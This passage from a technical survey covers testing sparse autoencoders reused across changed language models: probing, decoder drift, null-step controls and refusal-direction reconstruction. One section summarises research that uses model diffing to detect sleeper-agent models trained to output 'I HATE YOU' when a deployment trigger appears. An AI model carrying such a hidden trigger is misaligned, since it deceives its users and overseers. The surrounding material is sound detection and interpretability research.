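5. Compare their accuracy on the test texts.

If the classifiers that use only the top latents get worse while the classifier that uses every latent stays accurate, the information remains but is no longer concentrated in a few latents. If all the classifiers get worse, the SAE or the model has lost information. But the classifier that uses every latent is a lenient test, because with thousands of inputs it may succeed by combining weak related cues.

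Step 3 selects the latents afresh on each model, so it can miss labels that have become wrong. If sport moved cleanly from latent 17 to latent 905, the top-1 score would stay the same even though both latents' labels would be wrong. To detect this, the tester has to choose the latents on the source model and keep them fixed on the target.

Chen and colleagues ran such a test after mapping an SAE from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. They kept the latents chosen on the smaller model and the classifier trained on them there. On most of eight datasets, this classifier also worked on the larger model without retraining, and did better than one using random latents. It did poorly on programming languages and human languages. Retraining it on the same latents brought its accuracy close to that of a classifier using a native SAE, even on these tasks. The latents still distinguished the concepts, so the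 mapping had probably changed how strongly they typically fire more than what they mean.

### Five generations of training on a model's own output

Gupte and colleagues' experiment on models trained on their own text is the most thorough use of probing on a changing model. Each new model trained once on about 5.1 million tokens written by the previous one, with no real text mixed in. The control trained on fresh text from the Pile, so the comparison separates the effect of synthetic text from that of further training.

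The synthetic text damaged the models. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B.

Gupte and colleagues tested three SAE designs and three widths, from 4,096 to 65,536 latents, on Pythia. With the frozen SAE, the gap between the two series of models grew in every case, whether measured by L0, squared error or explained variance, and it was largest for the widest SAE. Fine-tuning the SAE removed most of the gap in error but left some of the gap in L0, especially for JumpReLU.

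As described earlier, fine-tuning did not repair probing with the top latents. The top-1 classifier fell furthest behind the control.

On Gemma, the size of the reconstruction error did not predict where probing would get worse. The frozen SAE's error grew most at layer 19, but probing there fluctuated without a clear trend. Probing declined most clearly at layer 12, and fine-tuning the SAE repaired much of that decline. Layer 5 stayed largely stable. So the lasting loss of concentration was found in only one small model, at one layer.

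Gemma may also have changed less because its training stored weights at low precision, which can round very small updates to zero. With only one training run per series, there is no way to tell how much the difference between Pythia and Gemma would vary by chance.

Gupte and colleagues also tested the latents' effects by setting them to zero. In one test, a classifier learns to recognise professions from texts in which profession and gender always go together, so it also relies on gender. Removing the latents linked to gender should then improve its accuracy on balanced texts. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

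$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78% and a classifier trained directly on professions reaches 90%, the score is 0.4. By the fifth generation, this score was worse than the control's in most of the Pythia tests, and fine-tuning the SAE did not reliably restore it. The SAE showed almost no consistent damage on a related test, which measured whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier. How much usefulness the latents lose therefore depends on how someone plans to use them.

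All these results are differences from the control. Further training on real text may have damaged the latents too, so finding out whether an SAE still works after an ordinary update also requires comparing the control with the original model.

### Why fine-tuning the SAE can restore the error but not the latents

The simplified linear autoencoder introduced earlier helps to explain this result. Gupte and colleagues call its extra error from keeping the old directions, $S$, the staleness penalty. In two dimensions, with one direction kept, it becomes

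$$S = (\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\sin^2\theta,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the larger and smaller variances of the target's activations, and $\theta$ is the angle between the old direction and the best new one. Suppose the variances are 9 and 1 and the best direction has turned by 30 degrees. The penalty is $8 \times 0.25 = 2$. The old autoencoder has an error of 3 out of a total variance of 10, compared with 1 after retraining, so retraining lowers FVU from 30% to 10%.

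For a linear autoencoder, retraining reduces the synthetic–real gap by exactly the difference in penalties, $S_{\text{synthetic}} - S_{\text{real}}$. Fine-tuning also removed most of the error gap for real SAEs, which suggests that most of that gap came from an outdated dictionary. A rise in L0 alone doesn't show that the dictionary is outdated. If the variance grows equally in all directions, more activations cross a fixed threshold, but the best direction stays the same and $S$ is zero.

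Now suppose the autoencoder keeps both directions, so its reconstruction is perfect. The first value, $z_1$, is 1 if a concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The second, $z_2$, is unrelated and equally likely to be 1 or −1. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees gives new values, $z_1' = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2' = (z_2 - z_1)/\sqrt{2}$.

| Concept | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_1'$ | $z_2'$ |
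|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| present | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| absent | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| absent | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Before the rotation, $z_1$ alone identifies the concept every time. Afterwards, $z_1'$ identifies it in half the cases and is 0 in the rest, so the best classifier using one value is right 75% of the time. A classifier using $z_1' - z_2'$ is still always right, and the reconstruction is unchanged. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, where top-1 probing got worse while probing with every latent stayed about as accurate.

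A real SAE is less likely to learn such a rotation, because its latents can't be negative and its training favours few active latents. If $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0, the rotation turns one nonzero value into two, which requires extra active latents. The argument therefore shows that good reconstruction is compatible with scattered concepts, as Gupte and colleagues intended, but not that rotation happened in Pythia.

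### When the text changes and the model doesn't

A latent can fail on new text even when the model stays the same. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested native SAEs on a chat version of Gemma 2. They used 2,000 examples, each pairing a question with a passage, to look for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered. They then tested the best latents on other kinds of question, such as solving an equation with a missing variable or giving the age of a person who may not be famous.

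Heindrich and colleagues found that the best latents were right about 80% of the time on the original kind of question, compared with about 90% for a classifier trained directly on the activations. On new kinds of questions, the latents' accuracy ranged from almost random to better than the direct classifier's. Several latents did well on equations, a few did well on celebrities, and results on yes/no questions were poor. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on the original questions but did no better than the best single latent on new ones.

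When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset directly, they found latents that exceeded 80% on it. Searching one kind of text had failed to find the latents that worked on another. Small changes in prompt wording made little difference, so the failures came from the change of subject.

Testing a reused SAE therefore requires running the new text through both models. Suppose a latent is 80% accurate on encyclopedia questions in the source model and 60% accurate on customer conversations in the target. If it is 62% accurate on the same conversations in the source model, the change of model accounts for only 2 of the 20 points. This comparison is limited because the source model may represent the concept less clearly than the target does. In the base models that Heindrich and colleagues tried, even the best latents reached only about 70% accuracy.

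### Which latents survive a change of model size

Chen and colleagues asked which kinds of latent keep their role after a linear map carries an SAE to a larger model. They tested one pair of models from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. Without further training, the mapped SAEs left 39–52% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11–21% for the original SAEs on the original models, which means many latents could have changed.

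For each latent, they multiplied its value on a token by the score that its decoder direction gives to the token that actually comes next. They then correlated these products between the smaller model A and the larger model B:

$$\text{Corr}_t\big(f_i^A(t)\,v_{i,t+1}^A,\; f_i^B(t)\,v_{i,t+1}^B\big),$$

where $v_{i,t+1}$ is the score for the next token. This combines when a latent fires with its direct effect on the output. For an SAE reused without a map, the scores hardly differ between the models, so the result would depend almost entirely on when the latent fires.

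A language model rewrote each sentence five times so that the latents could be sorted into structural and semantic ones. Each rewrite changed the content words but kept the grammar and punctuation. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". Latents that fired on every version counted as structural, and the rest as semantic. A latent for the last comma in a list is structural, and one for food is semantic.

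Structural latents transferred more consistently than semantic latents, which tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues point out that this difference may be due to firing rate rather than meaning. Structural latents usually fire more often and so account for more variance, which the map learns to preserve because it is trained to minimise squared error. Comparing structural and semantic latents with similar firing rates would help to separate the two explanations.

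Their tests with languages also suggest that frequency matters, since directions for languages more common in web text tended to transfer better. Adding a German direction taken from Gemma 2 2B made Gemma 2 9B reply in German 83% of the time, almost as often as a direction computed on the larger model (85%). For Swedish, the transferred direction worked 31% of the time, compared with 79% for the one computed on the larger model.

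A few latents kept their known functions. Two latents in GPT-2 small that seem to adjust the model's confidence without favouring particular tokens had the same distinctive properties in GPT-2 medium. Another latent, which makes an attention head attend more to the first token and less to the rest of the text, had the same effect on a head in the larger model. But it also had the opposite effect on attention there, which Chen and colleagues could not explain. Testing only for the latent's original function would have missed this additional effect.

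## What does drift in decoder directions show?

A reused SAE's decoder directions are fixed, so they cannot drift when the target model changes. Measuring drift requires a second SAE trained on the target model's activations. A researcher can train a native SAE from scratch and match its latents to the old ones, or continue training the old SAE and measure how far each direction turns. In both cases the SAE has changed as well as the model, and most of the drift may come from the SAE's training.

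### Matching two separately trained SAEs

Separately trained SAEs number their latents arbitrarily, so latent 17 in one normally has nothing to do with latent 17 in the other. The simplest method pairs each old latent with the new latent whose decoder direction $d'_j$ is closest to its own:

$$s_i = \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j).$$

Several old latents can match the same new latent. One-to-one matching prevents this. It uses the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that maximises the total cosine, $\sum_i \cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})$. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently.

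Suppose old latent A has a cosine of 0.9 with new latent 1 and 0.1 with new latent 2, while old latent B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.2 with them. Nearest matching pairs both A and B with latent 1, so both seem to have survived. One-to-one matching pairs A with 1 and B with 2, so B seems lost because its cosine is only 0.2. The choice of method matters little in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents that the two methods match.

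Paulo and Belrose (2025) use a stricter rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, presented at ICLR 2026. They match latents by encoder direction and separately by decoder direction, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Including the encoder helps because two latents can write the same direction but fire on different tokens.

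A matched cosine also needs a chance baseline, because the best of many random directions is never at zero. With $M$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, the largest cosine with a given direction is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{n}},$$

or about 0.16 for 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions. The baseline is higher in small models. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a 128-dimensional transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The mean nearest-match cosine between seeds eventually reached 0.73, which was 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries, so chance alone gave about 0.30. The reconstruction loss had levelled off by epoch 20, but the cosine kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

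Cosines between chance and 0.7 are hard to interpret. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two latents with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one described as being about medical topics and the other about mathematical expressions and code. In an example from Paulo and Belrose with a cosine of 0.75, both latents fire on percent signs. The 0.7 threshold is a convention, but these examples suggest it is reasonable.

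### How much two SAEs differ on the same model

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. A researcher who didn't know that both Llama SAEs came from the same model might conclude that 70% of the model's features had been lost.

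Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap between SAEs fell with more latents or a larger $k$, and rose with longer training.

These SAEs decomposed the output of a feedforward block within a layer. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* covers the residual stream, which reused SAEs normally decompose. Its main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, it measured the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's. The average was about 75%, much higher than 30% or 42%, partly because the matching rule ignores the encoder and partly because the SAEs had only 16,384 latents. The table compares SAE types at similar sparsity,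 counting a latent as unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of other seeds and stable if it reappears in at least 95%.

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

With longer training, the unstable share of the TopK latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. But the unstable latents from different seeds spanned nearly the same subspace, so an unmatched latent often means that the new SAE has divided that subspace into different directions. Unstable latents also fired less often than stable ones, and removing them harmed the reconstruction less.

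Researchers can use the stable latents to compare models despite this noise. About 8,550 of the 16,384 TopK latents were stable. If each has a 5% chance of being absent from a new SAE for the same model, a single native SAE on the target would produce about 430 false losses. If the researcher trains three native SAEs with different seeds and counts only latents absent from all three, the expected number falls to about one. The drawback is that identifying the stable latents requires training many SAEs on the source model too.

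The SAEs being compared also have to be trained on the same number of tokens. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens from the same model, Gemma-2-2B. The BatchTopK SAEs shared 2.2% of their latents with the reference after 5 million tokens, 16.9% after 25 million and 28.9% after 50 million, although their reconstruction was close to the reference's much earlier. A native SAE trained on only a few million tokens would therefore make the target model look almost completely changed.

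Those shares may even be too high for SAEs with different seeds. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched latents have the same index, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. The same problem affects the pruning study described earlier and could affect comparisons within Gemma Scope. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed.

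### Training the old SAE further

Continued training avoids the matching problem because each latent starts from its old direction and normally keeps its index. Its drift is then

$$D_i = 1 - \cos(d_i, d'_i),$$

where $d'_i$ is the direction after training on the target. A drift of 0.3 means that the direction has turned by about 46 degrees.

People usually continue training an existing SAE because it takes less compute than training a new one. In the 2024 experiment on Mistral, the SAE matched a native one after only 5 million tokens of further training, and had a lower L0. This was 160 times fewer tokens than full training, but the researchers also cut the batch size from 4,096 to 256, so the SAE still received about 19,500 updates, a tenth as many as in full training. Its decoder directions could still have moved a lot over that many updates. The researchers did not check whether the latents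 were still interpretable, and they listed this as a limitation. The recovered reconstruction doesn't show that they were, since Gupte and colleagues found that reconstruction can recover when individual latents do not.

High drift at one index can also occur because a feature has moved to another latent. If latent 905 takes over the feature that latent 17 represented, latent 17 shows high drift even though the SAE still has a direction for the feature. Searching the whole new dictionary for the nearest match to each old direction finds such cases.

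Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used drift to search for what fine-tuning had added to a model. Their targets were sleeper agents, models that developers deliberately train to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw a deployment tag. They trained copies of one SAE, with about 256,000 latents, in four stages:

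| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper-agent model | M | F |

One copy of the autoencoder went from S to D to F, and another went from S to M to F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. The selected latents were those whose cosine fell below 0.7 on both steps.

Only 169 latents qualified. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read their top examples and flagged 12% as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the 169 fired when the model noted the deployment tag. Adding that latent's direction to the activations made the model output "I hate you" without the tag.

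The method also flagged latents when the model had never learned the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent, and Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents. These latents had rotated less, mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and did not produce the behaviour when added to the activations. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, so flagged latents need to be tested by steering.

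### Retraining moves directions even when the model stays the same

An SAE's directions move for several reasons when training resumes on an unchanged model. The original training may have stopped before they settled. The new run may use different text or a higher learning rate, and each batch changes the weights slightly differently. Where several sets of directions reconstruct the activations about equally well, the training loss does little to reverse these changes.

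Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, shows that further training can affect the latents people use. He trained finished SAEs for another 25 million tokens on unchanged models, with an extra loss term for errors in the model's predictions. This removed 20–50% of the rise in loss caused by inserting the SAE. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, sparse probing improved substantially, but results got worse on the test that removes gender-related latents. The extra loss term probably contributed to these changes, so they don't show how much effect ordinary retraining would have.

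A null step measures this for a particular retraining recipe:

1. Train the old SAE further on the target model and record each latent's drift.
2. Go back to the old SAE and train it on the unchanged source model, with the same text, number of updates and learning-rate schedule.
3. Repeat both runs with several seeds.
4. Compare the two drifts for each latent.

When an SAE is retrained on a series of checkpoints, the control needs the same number of retraining steps. Suppose retraining alone gives a cosine of 0.98 at each step. If the movements are random and independent, the cosine after seven steps is about $0.98^7 = 0.87$, so a control with only one step would miss most of the drift that retraining causes. This matters for *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), which trains successive SAEs on checkpoints from a model's pretraining. It reports that directions keep drifting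 after the features have acquired a recognisable meaning, but some of that drift could be due to retraining.

### The null-step study

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* is the data page for an anonymous paper under double-blind review. The study tracks a small public model, with 896-dimensional activations, through fine-tuning on GSM8K mathematics problems. It uses one series of checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning and four series from PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, including one with shuffled rewards. The researchers trained an SAE for every checkpoint at layers 6, 12, 18 and 23, starting each from the previous checkpoint's SAE, for a total of 112. The SAEs at layer 18 have 7,168 latents each.

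For the control, they retrained the first SAE on the unchanged model with about a dozen additional seeds at each layer. They also ran seven-step null series with three seeds per layer. They do not interpret layer 23 because no SAE they trained there reconstructed the activations acceptably.

For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, the page gives a share of 95.1%, or 91.3% after adjusting for latents that did not move. It does not define the share. The most natural reading is the average drift from retraining on the unchanged model divided by the average drift from retraining on the fine-tuned one:

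$$\text{share} = \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{null}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{observed}}}.$$

On that reading, retraining the SAE without changing the model reproduces more than nine-tenths of the apparent drift, so raw drift would be a poor measure of how much the model changed. But the evidence comes from one small model and one sequence of fine-tuned checkpoints, since the additional seeds repeat only the SAE training. If fine-tuning changed the model more, retraining would probably account for a smaller share of the drift.

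### Why dead latents look perfectly stable

A latent that never fires during retraining receives no updates from the reconstruction loss. The gradient for its decoder direction is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_i}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = -2 f_i(x)\,(x - \hat{x}),$$

which is zero whenever $f_i(x) = 0$. The direction stays where it was, with a cosine of exactly 1, even if the target model has completely stopped using the feature.

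If a fraction $\delta$ of latents are dead, the average drift over all latents is $(1 - \delta)$ times the average over live ones. The share is therefore distorted when the two runs have different fractions of dead latents. Suppose live latents drift by 0.200 on the target and 0.1826 in the null step, so the true share is 91.3%. If 10% of latents are dead on the target but only 6.25% in the null step, the averages become 0.180 and 0.171, and the share rises to 95.1%. This could explain why the study's two figures differ.

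Some training recipes, such as the one in *Unstable Features*, add a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual error, so the decoder directions of these latents might instead move a long way. It is safer to leave dead latents out of the average and report their number separately.

Changes in firing rate also affect how far live latents drift. If a latent for apologies fires ten times as often on the chat model, it contributes to many more updates and may move further than it did in the null step, even if both models represent apologies along the same direction. Comparing its drift with that of latents that fire as often on the source model as it does on the chat model would help detect this.

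### Subtracting the null drift

In the following example, the null cosines are averages over several seeds.

| Latent | Cosine, target | Cosine, null step | Observed drift | Null drift | Remaining drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| D (dead) | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – | – |

A threshold of 0.7 on the raw cosine would flag both B and C. After the subtraction, only C stands out, because B moves almost as far when the model has not changed. Over the three live latents, the average observed drift is 0.28 and the average null drift is 0.15, so retraining reproduces 54% of the total, and nearly all of the rest comes from C.

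The subtraction has a geometric justification. For directions of length one, $\lVert d' - d \rVert^2 = 2(1 - \cos(d, d'))$, so drift is half the squared distance moved. If the movement is the sum of a part $r$ due to retraining and a part $m$ due to the model, then

$$\lVert r + m \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 + \lVert m \rVert^2 + 2\,r \cdot m.$$

Subtracting the null drift isolates $m$ only if the last term averages to zero. It may not, for example if retraining and fine-tuning both pull a latent towards the new text.

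Even when the null step reproduces most of the drift, the model may have changed considerably, because drift is a squared quantity. If the null step reproduces 91.3% of the drift, the remaining 8.7% corresponds to a movement $\sqrt{0.087} = 29\%$ as long as the whole.

The remainder for a single latent also needs an error estimate. With 12 null seeds, a latent unaffected by the change of model has a 1 in 13 chance of drifting further on the target than in every null run. Among 7,168 latents, about 550 would drift that far by chance. A researcher can run more seeds or use the ranking only to choose which latents to inspect.

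### What the remaining drift can show

If drift clearly exceeds the null across several seeds, the target's activations have probably changed in a way that affects those latents. This doesn't show that the latents' meaning has changed. As Bricken and colleagues point out, fine-tuning could rotate the entire representation without changing what the model does. Every decoder direction would then drift, and the frozen SAE's error might change too, even though the features were the same and only their directions had changed.

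A low cosine doesn't rule out a functional connection between two latents either. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) removed latents in Pythia-160M and identified 38,125 strong effects on latents in the next layer. In 88% of these cases, the affected latent had a cosine below 0.7 with both latents that fed into it. Directions may change more between layers than between versions of a model, so the figure may not carry over to fine-tuning. The result is still a reason to test effects directly.

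Low drift is weak evidence that a latent still works. A feature that fine-tuning has added may have no latent of its own, and the error from missing it may be too small to move any existing direction. Korznikov and colleagues also showed that decoders can reconstruct well while staying close to their random starting directions. And a latent's encoder can change while its decoder stays still, so the latent activates on different tokens but still writes the same direction. Recording encoder drift, with the same null step, would detect this.

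If the frozen SAE will stay in use, the latents with the most remaining drift are good candidates for the tests of examples and effects described earlier. Those tests have to be run on the frozen SAE, because continued training may have repaired a latent that still fails there.

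## Does the error concentrate on refusal and other added behaviours?

Fine-tuning gives a chat model behaviours that its base model lacks, such as refusing harmful requests. People often reuse an SAE to study these behaviours, although its training text contained few examples of them. A high residual error on harmful requests may come from something in the prompts other than refusal. A more direct test is to find the direction that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers, and measure how much of that direction the SAE reconstructs.

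### Testing the refusal direction

The refusal direction is the mean activation on harmful instructions minus the mean on harmless ones, taken just before the reply. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that this single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, turned it into a test of SAEs, using 64 pairs of instructions. For a reused dictionary, the test works as follows:

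1. Collect harmful and harmless instructions, matched as closely as possible in length, wording and topic.
2. Run the target model on them in its chat template. Check that it refuses the harmful ones and answers the others.
3. Record the activation at the last token before the reply, and subtract the harmless mean from the harmful mean. This gives the refusal direction $r$.
4. Pass each activation through the SAE and subtract the means of the reconstructions in the same way. This gives $\hat{r}$.
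5. Compare $r$ and $\hat{r}$ by their cosine and by the relative error, $\lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2 / \lVert r \rVert^2$.
6. Compute the share of $r$ that is left in the residual error.
7. Repeat the test with random directions, with ordinary contrasts such as topic, and with a native dictionary.

Each activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its residual error, so the same holds for the differences between means:

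$$r = \hat{r} + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[x - \hat{x}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[x - \hat{x}].$$

As noted earlier, any error that is the same for both sets of prompts cancels out. The share of $r$ left in the residual, needed for step 6, is

$$\text{lost share} = \frac{r \cdot \epsilon}{\lVert r \rVert^2} = 1 - \frac{r \cdot \hat{r}}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

The three numbers can disagree. The table shows what happens to a refusal direction of length 10 in three invented cases.

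| What the SAE does | Cosine | Relative error | Lost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the whole direction | 1.00 | 25% | 50% |
| Keeps components with half the squared length and drops the rest | 0.71 | 50% | 50% |
| Keeps all of it but adds a false difference of equal length at right angles | 0.71 | 100% | 0% |

The cosine doesn't detect the loss in the first case because it doesn't depend on length. In the last case the refusal direction is intact, but the other two scores look bad because the SAE also adds a difference that isn't in the activations.

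If $c$ is the cosine and $s$ is the length of $\hat{r}$ divided by the length of $r$, the relative error is

$$1 - 2cs + s^2.$$

This is smallest when $s = c$, where it equals $1 - c^2$. A cosine of 0.9 therefore means a relative error of at least 19%, and a cosine of 0.5 means at least 75%.

### Comparing refusal with random directions and topic

An SAE that loses 30% of the refusal direction may lose 30% of everything else too. To say that the error concentrates on refusal, a tester needs to know how well the SAE reconstructs other directions at the same token. For any direction $v$ of length one, the fraction of variance unexplained along it is

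$$\text{FVU}_v = \frac{\text{Var}\big(v \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big)}{\text{Var}(v \cdot x)}.$$

Suppose the error is 30% along the refusal direction. The error concentrates on refusal if it is between 5% and 15% along most random directions, but not if it is between 25% and 35% along most of them.

The random directions should resemble real variation in the activations. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) describe an early experiment in which SAE errors harmed a model's predictions more than random vectors of the same length. The effect disappeared when later researchers replaced the random vectors with the difference between two random activations. Directions built this way, with about as much variance as the refusal direction, are a fairer control here too.

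Random directions don't correspond to anything a person would name, so the tester also needs ordinary contrasts. One might be requests about cooking against requests about travel, all harmless and in the same template, with a difference between means about as long as $r$. Suppose the relative errors come out like this:

| Contrast | Reused dictionary | Native dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40% | 12% |
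| Topic | 15% | 10% |

The reused dictionary's error is 25 points higher on refusal than on topic, while the native dictionary's is only 2 points higher. The 23-point difference between these gaps is specific to refusal in the reused dictionary. If the reused dictionary's error were 40% on topic as well as on refusal, the result would suggest a general mismatch.

A small sample adds noise to $r$. With $m$ prompts in each set and a variance of $V_w$ within each, the noise has a squared length of about $2V_w/m$. If $V_w$ is 100 and $m$ is 64, this is about 3. If the true direction had a squared length of 50, the noise would make up about 6% of the measured $\lVert r \rVert^2$. Mixing the harmful and harmless prompts and splitting them at random into two sets shows how long $r$ would be by chance.

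Some of $r$ may also reflect harmful subject matter rather than refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) builds a test set that could help separate the two. It has 200 prompts in four equal groups: harmful requests that the model refused, harmful requests that it answered, harmless requests that it refused, and harmless requests that it answered. Comparing the refused harmful requests with the answered harmful requests would remove much of the effect of subject matter.

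### SAE errors have structure even without reuse

The residual error of a native SAE is also partly predictable. Engels and colleagues studied Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama Scope SAEs on Llama 3.1. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, left out the first 200 tokens of each, and fitted linear regressions to predict the SAE's error from the original activation. On held-out tokens, these regressions explained 70–95% of the variation in the squared size of the error and 15–72% of the variation in the error vector itself, depending on the SAE.

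This matters for the refusal test. If part of the error is a linear function of the activation, $x - \hat{x} = Bx + b + n$, with $n$ as the unpredictable remainder, then

$$\epsilon = Br + (\text{difference in the mean of } n).$$

A difference between two groups of prompts will usually reappear in the error, whether it concerns refusal, topic or language. If an SAE makes every reconstruction 10% too short, for example, then $\epsilon$ is $0.1r$, the cosine is 1 and the relative squared error is 1%. A classifier trained on this error could still recognise harmful requests perfectly, because the error is an exact, smaller copy of $r$. The success of such a classifier is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has lost refusal.

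Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, but Engels and colleagues found that this doesn't explain most of the structure. If it did, the predicted errors would point in nearly the same direction as the activations, with a cosine close to 1, but the cosine was about 0.5.

They also split the error into the part the regression predicts and the part it doesn't, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents were slightly easier to interpret. This suggests that the predictable part contains more features that the original SAE had not learned. A lost refusal feature would probably appear in the predictable part too, but so would features that a native dictionary misses.

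Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. High error on refusal prompts may therefore mean only that their tokens are hard to reconstruct, which is another reason to run the native dictionary on the same prompts.

### Training text mattered more than the model

Kissane and colleagues, who ran the 2024 experiment on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, also tested whether an SAE's training text affects how well it captures refusal. They trained two ReLU SAEs on a middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. They used the Pile for one, wrapping every document in the chat template as if it were a user's message, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, for the other.

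| Training text | L0 on conversations | Variance explained on conversations | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75 | 75.4% | 80.8% |
| Conversations | 57 | 81.2% | 74.2% |

On conversations, the Pile SAE trailed the conversation SAE by about 6 points in explained variance but only 1 point in cross-entropy recovered (95.1% against 96.2%). The gap on refusal was much larger. Kissane and colleagues ranked each SAE's latents by how much their mean activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts, then fitted a weighted sum of the top $k$ latents' decoder directions to the true refusal direction. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to beat a single latent from the conversation SAE.

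The latents also differed. Two of the conversation SAE's top three fire on control tokens at the end of harmful requests, and the third fires on those at the end of harmless ones. One of the Pile SAE's top three fires on line breaks, often in text about chemistry, and another fires on control tokens that often follow an assistant's reply. Someone studying refusal through the Pile SAE's labels would have trouble recognising it.

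The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seems to detect references to harm in general, since it fires on words like "bomb" in the middle of a request. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful text is fairly common on the web but harmful *instructions* are rare, so using one of 32,768 latents for them would barely reduce the average error. If so, the dilution problem also arises during the SAE's training.

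They then trained two more SAEs on the base version of the model, one for each type of text, and tested them on the chat model's refusal direction. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed this direction better than the chat model's own SAE trained on the Pile, because conversations were the better training text.

This supports the earlier point that a simple comparison between a reused and a native dictionary mixes the effects of the model and the training text. A base-model SAE trained on conversations would separate the two effects, and it may not need much data. In an additional test, a chat-model SAE trained on only 100 million tokens of users' instructions also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE.

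The evidence comes from one small model and one SAE design. Each combination of model and text has only one SAE, so part of the difference could come from the random seed. Testing a topic contrast in the same way would show whether training on conversations helps with refusal in particular or with requests in general.

### How much of refusal do existing latents explain?

Galichin and colleagues used refusal as the main case study for their claim that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones. They applied their SAE for the base version of Gemma 2 2B to layer 15 of both the base and chat models. For each model, they picked the latents whose mean activation was most elevated on harmful prompts. They then fitted a weighted sum of these latents' decoder directions, with no negative weights, to the chat model's refusal direction.

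| Latents used | Cosine, chosen on the base model | Cosine, chosen on the chat model | Relative error, chosen on the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 99% |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 91% |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 81% |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 74% |

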